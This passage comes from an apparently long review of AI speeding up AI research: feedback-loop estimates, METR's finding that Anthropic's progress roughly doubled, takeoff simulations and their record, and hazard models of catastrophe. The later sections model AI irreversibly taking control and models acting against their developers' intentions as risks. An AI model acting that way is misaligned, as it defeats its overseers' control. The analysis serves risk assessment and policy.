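But the pessimistic version also relies most on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that developers spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is the variable whose effect they wanted to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later, very different estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024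 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but the public data do not show whether it did.

### Progress that depends on scale

Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, which is a reason to hope that small experiments will be enough. This ability helps less if the most valuable ideas look unimpressive in small tests, and there is now evidence that some did.

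*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It also considered whether some improvements work better at large scale, and the data suggested that this effect was negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same effect by experiment and found that it was not negligible.

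Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the network needed to perform equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made a 7.9-fold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

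They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more at scale, multiplies the gain by 3.7. The total gain at that level of computing power is about 3,360 times, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

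A controlled experiment is better evidence on this point than a statistical fit to old publications. However, the study extrapolates far from its experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million parameters, and small changes in the fitted trend for LSTMs would change the total considerably. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and it did not test improvements in data.

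The growth of algorithmic efficiency is hard to define because efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern models would show efficiency growing by 63% a year if compared with an LSTM, but no growth if compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the models' only advantage over the Transformer is a constant factor of two. An efficiency index of this kind can therefore keep rising while developers find nothing new. The relevant figure for a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips is progress at a given scale, which has been slower. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5 times a year at small scale to 10 times a year for everything that goes into a model. The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

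### How much AI speeds up researchers

AI's contribution to research effort is the least certain part of the loop. The usual measure is uplift, the ratio of what a researcher gets done with AI to what they get done without it. The best-known experiment is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Those tools are nearly two years old, so the trial is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring later gains.

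More recent figures are self-reported. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 estimated their uplift at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about four times, according to the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April. Such answers are weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

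Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid the problem by working from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output must have grown by less. For example, if code counted for a third of research output and nothing else changed, eight times as much code would double research output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and each gave an uplift above two. The calculation assumes that the average line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when machines write most of it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

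The companies' own figures show how much work they have handed over to AI. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI carried out on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

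These figures leave little doubt that AI does a lot of the work, but its share of the work is different from uplift, because AI may take over the easiest quarter of a project and leave the slowest part to people. Consistent with this, Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, yet often fail at complicated debugging. AI's judgement is improving too. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

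### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into one scale. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training computing power, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms raise the index just as extra computing power does, so ε_{C,A} is 6.5 if capability is defined as the exponential of the index.

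For *r*, they take a tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year and a tripling of research inputs, so *r* = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The loop is then strong enough if

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

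Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much uplift each point has actually added, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the baseline. Anthropic released that model in February 2025 together with its coding agent, when there was no clear evidence of any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, so if the fourfold uplift that staff reported is right, each point added ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs.

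They use *r* = 1 throughout, and the table shows results for other values. Its first and last rows keep their assumption that research inputs triple each year and change only the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

| Source of *r* | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Strength of the loop if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year (small-scale progress) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
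| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest central estimate | 1.2 | 13% | 0.68 |
| Ho and Whitfill, highest central estimate | 1.9 | 8% | 1.07 |
| Efficiency grows 10 times a year (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, acceleration is self-sustaining when *r* is above about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r* for language models is higher than that, so by this formula self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun.

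That conclusion is premature, because the two papers measure research effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues count people, experiments and the running of AI researchers, and weight each by its cost. Ho and Whitfill count papers. If papers represent labour alone, as Chan and colleagues interpret them, the fourfold uplift can be used in the formula unchanged. But Ho and Whitfill meant papers to represent all research inputs together. On that reading, with a weight of one-third on labour, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by a factor of 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6, or about 3% per index point. The loop's strength is then only 0.36, even at an *r* of 1.9.

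The 9% probably overstates the average effect of better AI, which is all that ε_{R,C} should capture. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure behind it is very likely too high, and some of the uplift must come from running far more AI, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably added more than the first. If uplift had reached only 1.5 times after eight points, for instance, the next eight would have added 12% each. Whether the loop is about to become self-sustaining depends on how much the next point adds, which no published study has measured.

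Another way to estimate ε_{R,C} uses budgets instead of surveys. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, it equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3 that represents the advantage of better AI over more AI. At *r* = 1 and the upper value of 0.3, the loop would be self-sustaining once running AI took up half of the research budget. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not be quite enough. The 0.15 and 0.3 come from a 2023 study of much older models, and companies don't publish the share, so this method can't yet show whether the loop is self-sustaining, though it does give a reason to track the share.

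### Anthropic's faster pace

The most detailed outside study of a single developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

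Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

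METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the speed-up, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that chips for experiments should be treated separately from chips for training. A company whose researchers have many more ideas has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Quadrupling both inputs quadruples progress, but quadrupling labour alone multiplies it by only 2.1. Allowing for growth in research computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below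 50%.

A rough calculation supports the objection. In the industry-wide figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, so better algorithms supply around 40% of the yearly gain on the index. If training compute kept growing at that rate, algorithms would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast to double the pace of the index. By Tadepalli's formula, that would take a ninefold uplift from AI if the supply of research chips stayed on its old trend. Anthropic's own staff reported less than half that uplift. Anthropic's figures may differ from the industry's, but an explanation that includes more chips for experiments fits more easily.

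Outsiders cannot check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

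The question has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

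In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has crossed it. Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing from early November that Cotra quotes. The interval for the observed figure is 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with confidence whether the figure is above or below two.

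### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled entirely because of AI, the acceleration might not be self-sustaining, since it could fade without more staff or chips.

A single jump in research effort speeds up progress for a while even when *r* is well below 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a fourfold jump would double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the old rate would return once efficiency had doubled. That doubling would take about five and a half months for a developer whose efficiency had been tripling every year. Anyone who measured progress early in that period would see a large speed-up caused entirely by AI, even though the feedback loop was much too weak to sustain it.

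Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI's help. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. This faster trend began before there was good evidence that AI sped up programmers. AI can also do much of the research without raising the pace, if its work only offsets the extra effort a developer needs each year as ideas get harder to find.

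METR mainly compares average speeds before and after October 2025, and two averages cannot show whether the pace jumped once or is still rising. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless writes, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that on a naive extrapolation AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help. Cotra's naive extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence for faster progress in 2027, but Anthropic will probably also have more chips and money that year, so a further speed-up would not show that the loop can sustain itself.

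A more informative test would control how much computing power researchers have. Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning different amounts at random and comparing how many improvements the researchers find. If teams with few chips fell far behind however good their AI was, experiments would be the bottleneck, and most of the current acceleration would depend on continued spending. If those teams kept up, and found improvements faster with each new model, the higher estimates of *r* would deserve much more weight.

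## Computer simulations of a takeoff and their record so far

The strength of the feedback loop determines whether AI progress would keep speeding up, but funders also want to know when takeoff might begin and how long it might last. Forecasters try to answer these questions with simulations. A simulation starts from current spending, chips and algorithms, calculates how each changes the others over a short period, and repeats the calculation until AI reaches chosen milestones. This gives a date for each milestone, and the time between them gives the length of takeoff.

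### One year in a simulation

Most of these simulations track effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a developer's best model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore counts the same as doubling computing power. The forecaster then assumes a relationship between effective compute and the share of research tasks that AI can do.

Take an invented example with steps of one year. AI can do 20% of research tasks at the start, and every tenfold rise in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. Investors pay for enough chips to make the largest training run four times bigger each year. People working without AI, and adding staff and chips as they go, would triple algorithmic efficiency each year. The first year then goes like this:

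1. Investment quadruples the computing power used for training.
2. AI does its 20% of the tasks almost instantly and people concentrate on the other 80%, so research goes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.
3. Algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 3^1.25 ≈ 3.9, instead of 3.
4. Effective compute rises about 16-fold (4 × 3.9), which lifts the share of tasks AI can do from 20% to 44%.

In the second year, people have only 56% of the tasks left to do, so research goes 1.8 times as fast and the share AI can do reaches 73%. AI can do all the tasks after about 2.6 years, compared with 3.7 years if it had never helped with the research.

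This version mistakenly lets AI multiply the speed of progress without making later ideas harder to find. After one year, efficiency has risen 3.9-fold, compared with threefold without AI, so AI has used up some discoveries that people would otherwise have made later. If λ and β are both 1, ideas are now about 1.3 times as hard to find as they would have been without AI. The second year's speed-up therefore shrinks from 1.8 to 1.4, and efficiency rises 4.4-fold that year instead of sevenfold.

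Serious simulations also divide chips between training, experiments and running AI workers, and they limit how far extra workers can make up for a shortage of chips. Since nobody knows the right inputs, forecasters run the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range, and report the spread of results.

### From brains to benchmarks

Cunningham and colleagues describe Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model as an early formal model of takeoff. Davidson took his estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated it by comparison with the human brain. He split software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed a gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do them all. With Davidson's settings, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything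 people can) arrives in 2040 in the model.

That date now looks too late because the inputs grew faster than Davidson expected. With updated figures for chips and algorithms, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, also starts from the brain, but its simulated economy determines how much is invested in chips. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. The two models' developers do not claim that either handles the period after full automation well.

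The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. To estimate when takeoff would start, its forecasters used a benchmark instead of the human brain as their reference point. The benchmark was METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They extended the trend in these measurements until it reached a length they thought sufficient for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmers much faster and in many copies.

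A separate calculation covered takeoff. For each step from superhuman coder to superintelligence, the forecasters guessed how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed up the work. A step that would take people ten years takes six months if AI makes research 20 times as fast throughout.

In December 2025 the group merged the two parts and added research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste matters because chips for experiments stay limited even when AI can write all the code, and a researcher with better taste gets more out of each experiment.

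| Simulation | Main inputs | Result at central settings | Most influential assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Spending, chips, algorithms, share of tasks automated | AGI in 2040 | Effective compute needed to match the brain |
| GATE (2025) | The same, with investment decided inside the model | AGI in 2034 | Effective compute needed to match the brain |
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Length of coding tasks, guessed speed-ups from AI | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 | Shape of the task-length curve |
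| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Length of coding tasks, chips, staff, research taste | Superhuman coder in December 2031 | How fast research taste improves, for the length of takeoff |

### A curve that decides the date

The blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model in 2025. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely admiring response, the critique mainly targeted the possibility that task lengths grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

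An example shows why the shape of the curve matters so much. Suppose AI can handle one-hour tasks today, the next doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 50 months. AI reaches tasks that take a working month after 27 months, ten working years after 39 and a thousand working years after 44. With a constant doubling time, those milestones take 37, 71 and 105 months. A forecaster who assumes the accelerating curve can therefore badly misjudge how long a task a superhuman coder must handle and still get nearly the same date.

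The AI Futures Project's own later figures support titotal on this point. At median settings, its April 2025 model gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with the ordinary one. In the December model, with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, switching to the ordinary curve delays the automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, the measured length must become infinite at some date, which an exponential curve never does. But this argument does not establish when the acceleration would start or how fast it would be. Ord pointed out that the measure could also go to infinity because a system had become perfectly reliable at a narrow range of tasks.

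Titotal also objected that the model's curves fitted past data poorly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces many of the disagreements to how closely such curves should match past data, and argues that titotal's standard was too strict in several places. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that their model was the least bad available. Publishing it let readers see where the scenario's dates came from and gave critics like titotal something to improve on.

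This is a good defence of publishing the model, but it gives little reason to trust the model's dates. Lifland also released an updated version that fixed some of the problems. The May update to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

### Five years of corrections

The December 2025 model moved the date of the superhuman coder much further, from January 2027 to December 2031 at Lifland's median settings. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to overestimating how much AI would help before it could automate all coding. The forecasters had inadvertently let AI speed up progress without making later ideas harder to find, as in the invented example above. They had also assumed too much help from AI systems partway to the milestone, partly because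 of a bug. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added about a year, the need for chips to run experiments added another, and revised estimates of various inputs added the last. Corrections to the model changed the group's views more than any development in AI since April.

The expected takeoff also became longer. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if better research taste is the only source of improvement. If the first doubling took two months, ten doublings would take about six and a half months at the old ratio and over four years at the new one. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the new model also includes growth in chips and improvements in coding. With those included, the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff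 at least as fast as the AI 2027 model's median.

The group then moved its dates partway back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median for the automation of coding went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was now an AI that a developer would rather keep than its human programmers. The revisions were based partly on measurements, as the forecasters now estimated that task lengths were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. But Kokotajlo also cut the task length required for the milestone from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That was a judgement about what the benchmark means, which new data on task lengths could not have settled.

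The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) gives most weight to a different quantity, the speed-up that programmers get from AI. The simplest version of its forecast uses three numbers, for which Kokotajlo gives median estimates: programmers with AI currently work twice as fast, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and AI could replace programmers at a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in about May 2028.

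This is easier to interpret than a task length, but it relies on a speed-up that nobody has measured well. The wait is nine months with the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of three and a half months. It is 33 months with a speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study. METR thought its range was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

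Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating task lengths, programmers' speed-up and company revenue gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but weaker than three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share most of one model and the same few people chose the settings for each. The update acknowledges that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views.

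### Predictions and outcomes

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions to be worth scoring, and its forecasters have scored them twice. The table combines results from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
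| Leading developer's revenue running at $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| Leading developer three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Zero to two months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
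| Leading developer secure against major criminal hackers in mid-2026 | Probably not |

Quantitative progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. In August the forecasters put the pace at 70–90%. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65% does not necessarily mean that progress caught up.

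Task lengths, the trend at the centre of titotal's critique, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had published, which they had drawn incorrectly. The model predicted this trend rather well, but the published graph misled readers who relied on it.

Forecasters outside the group also overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey run by the AI Digest, a project that tracks AI progress. Respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading developers by about half.

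*AI 2027* makes several bolder predictions for the end of 2026: the leading developer will earn $55 billion a year and be worth $2.5 trillion, and AI will make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up looked well behind schedule when the forecasters graded it early in the year. In October, METR estimated that the pace of model improvement at Anthropic had doubled, which suggests that the prediction may turn out close for at least one developer, although model improvement depends on chips as well as algorithms.

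### After full automation

These scores test the run-up to takeoff, meaning how fast chips, task lengths and revenue grow and whether AI has begun to speed up research. They provide almost no evidence on whether successive doublings get shorter or longer once AI does all the research, which determines the length of takeoff.

AI Futures Project calculates that, at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff in *AI 2027* would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation lengthens the takeoff by the same proportion as the years before it, although slower-than-predicted benchmark progress in 2025 need not mean a slow takeoff. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

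The simulations give very wide ranges. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports the AI Futures Model's forecasts for the time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The medians lie between 9 and 18 months, but each forecast also gives a 10% chance of a much longer takeoff. The length exceeded with that probability ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years across the forecasts. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will start. In December 2025, he expected little evidence about the speed of takeoff within a year, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

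People who don't rely on these simulations have been more sceptical. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts put it at 20% and the superforecasters at 8%. A takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* would easily exceed that speed. With only 18 participants, the gap between the groups could be due to chance. The doubling METR has since estimated at Anthropic makes 8% look low, but it concerns one developer, and the deadline is still years away.

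Some inputs to the takeoff calculation can be measured before anyone fully automates research. Early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests research taste, suggested that Claude Opus 5 roughly matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland responded by raising the rate at which taste improves in the takeoff model.

The August update also added the time needed to retrain a model before new algorithms take effect, a delay that Ord had emphasised, and the simulated takeoff became somewhat slower. Developers could already report how long these delays are. Lifland still shortens the simulated takeoff by judgement, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

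### Where the 75% figure comes from

None of these simulations calculates the chance that takeoff ends in catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A widely cited set of risk figures associated with the plan comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, the project's follow-up post on American regulation.

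The post imagines a rule that caps the risk each developer may pose, and outside assessors who judge that risk. Developers would have to make a safety case, an argument that their risk is below the cap. The post supposes, "for the sake of example", that the assessors think a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. They think the rule could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The 18-month figure matches the upper end of the simulation's medians, but neither probability comes from a simulation. Gan builds a model of competing developers on these figures and calls them judgements.

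Kokotajlo's figures for the international plan are also judgements. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and that the scenario's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

The post on regulation converts its 40% chance of catastrophe into an average risk limit of about 1% a month for each of three developers. This is correct if takeoff still lasts 18 months, because a 40% chance is a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and dividing that by three developers and 18 months gives 0.95% a month. But the rule is meant to slow developers down when the danger is high. If it added a year to takeoff, the same 40% would be spread over 30 months, and the average limit would have to be below 0.6% a month.

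## How models turn speed into a probability of catastrophe

The monthly risk limits in the AI Futures Project's proposal are hazard rates. At 1% a month, the cumulative hazard after a year is 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11%. In general, a cumulative hazard *H* gives the probability

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

The cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe differ widely when the hazard is large. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50% rather than 37.5%.

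The simplest models leave out rivals and solve for how fast a single decision-maker should develop AI. Even then, economists disagree about whether slowing down makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

### Danger from having a capability and danger from reaching it

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates state hazard from step hazard, a distinction taken from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from the models a developer already runs. Its size depends on how capable they are, and it builds up over time because each month of use gives them more chances to act against the developer's intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable model, because a newly trained model may behave in ways its developer has never seen. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan compares the two to a mountain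 climb, where each day spent high up and each stretch climbed are dangerous.

A climber who takes twice as long covers the same rock but spends twice as many nights on the mountain. Let *F* be capability, running from 0 to 1, *h*(*F*) the state hazard per month and *k*(*F*) the step hazard per unit of capability. Without any safety research, the cumulative hazard is

$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,\frac{dt}{dF}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

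Time appears only in the left-hand integral, so slowing down raises state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

Slowing down can still lower the total if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Suppose that state hazard is 0.3% a month, and that the whole advance carries a step hazard of 0.10, spread evenly. The probability of catastrophe then depends on how much each month of safety research lowers both hazards:

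| Monthly fall in hazard from safety research | 12-month takeoff | 24-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 6.1% |

Safety research helps at either speed, but at 2% a month it is too slow to justify the extra year.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan combines these elements in one equation for the hazard rate:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

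Capability *F* is 0 when AI can do all coding and 1 when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Multiplying the step hazard, *k*(*F*), by the speed of progress, *dF/dt*, gives a monthly rate. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning models, seeing inside them and testing them. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both kinds of hazard. In the main version, all safety knowledge gained on today's models works equally well on later, stronger ones.

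Gan chose the numbers to match the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. To set the timing of the danger, Gan also assumes that half of the hazard is state hazard and that three-quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which the developer crosses in the last three months. The hazard rate therefore climbs from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. The rate can exceed one because it is not a probability. If it stayed at 1.2 for a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70%.

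The model also needs a figure for how quickly safety research builds knowledge. The AI Futures Project had supposed that regulation could cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which the developer carries on its usual safety research and its stock of chips stays the same. A 40% probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.511, and the pause itself adds 0.018 because the existing model stays in use. The year's knowledge must therefore multiply the remaining hazard by a factor *m* that satisfies

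$$0.018 + 1.386\,m = 0.511$$

The solution is *m* ≈ 0.36, so a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of all later hazard, with each month removing 8.3% of what remains.

This result restates the assumed fall in risk from 75% to 40%, so it provides no evidence about safety research. It also depends on treating regulation as a pause. If the AI Futures Project had assumed a 60% risk under regulation, the same equation would give a factor of about 0.65, and a 25% risk would give about 0.2. Gan also tried a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but lowered the risk after the pause to 10% to keep the proportional reduction the same. That test shows what happens if AI is less dangerous, but not how well safety research works. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

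### When extra time makes takeoff safer

With the fitted figure, an extra month at the start of takeoff removes about 0.119 of later hazard and adds only 0.002 while the developer waits. The benefit shrinks as takeoff goes on. After about month 16 of the 18, an extra month makes a catastrophe more likely, because the current model is by then dangerous to keep in use and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. This assumes that the danger ends with takeoff, perhaps because a superhuman AI still under control helps to align its successors. If the danger continued afterwards, late safety research would reduce more hazard.

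If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that lengthened takeoff from 18 months to 30 by limiting the chips used for capability research would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because the developer would keep accumulating chips during the pause and later pass through the most dangerous levels of capability faster. That benefit disappears if rushing makes each step more dangerous, which is why the AI Futures Project worries about chips accumulating during a pause.

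The unmeasured productivity of safety research also determines whether a regulator can promise both a low monthly risk and a limited delay. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model in Gan's scenario would be 57 times the limit, which is about 1.6% a month for each of three developers. At the fitted rate of learning, bringing it below the limit would take at least 17 months, even if every chip were devoted to safety research. Gan allows 30 months for the whole takeoff, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the fit implies, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the 30-month limit.

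### The case for going faster

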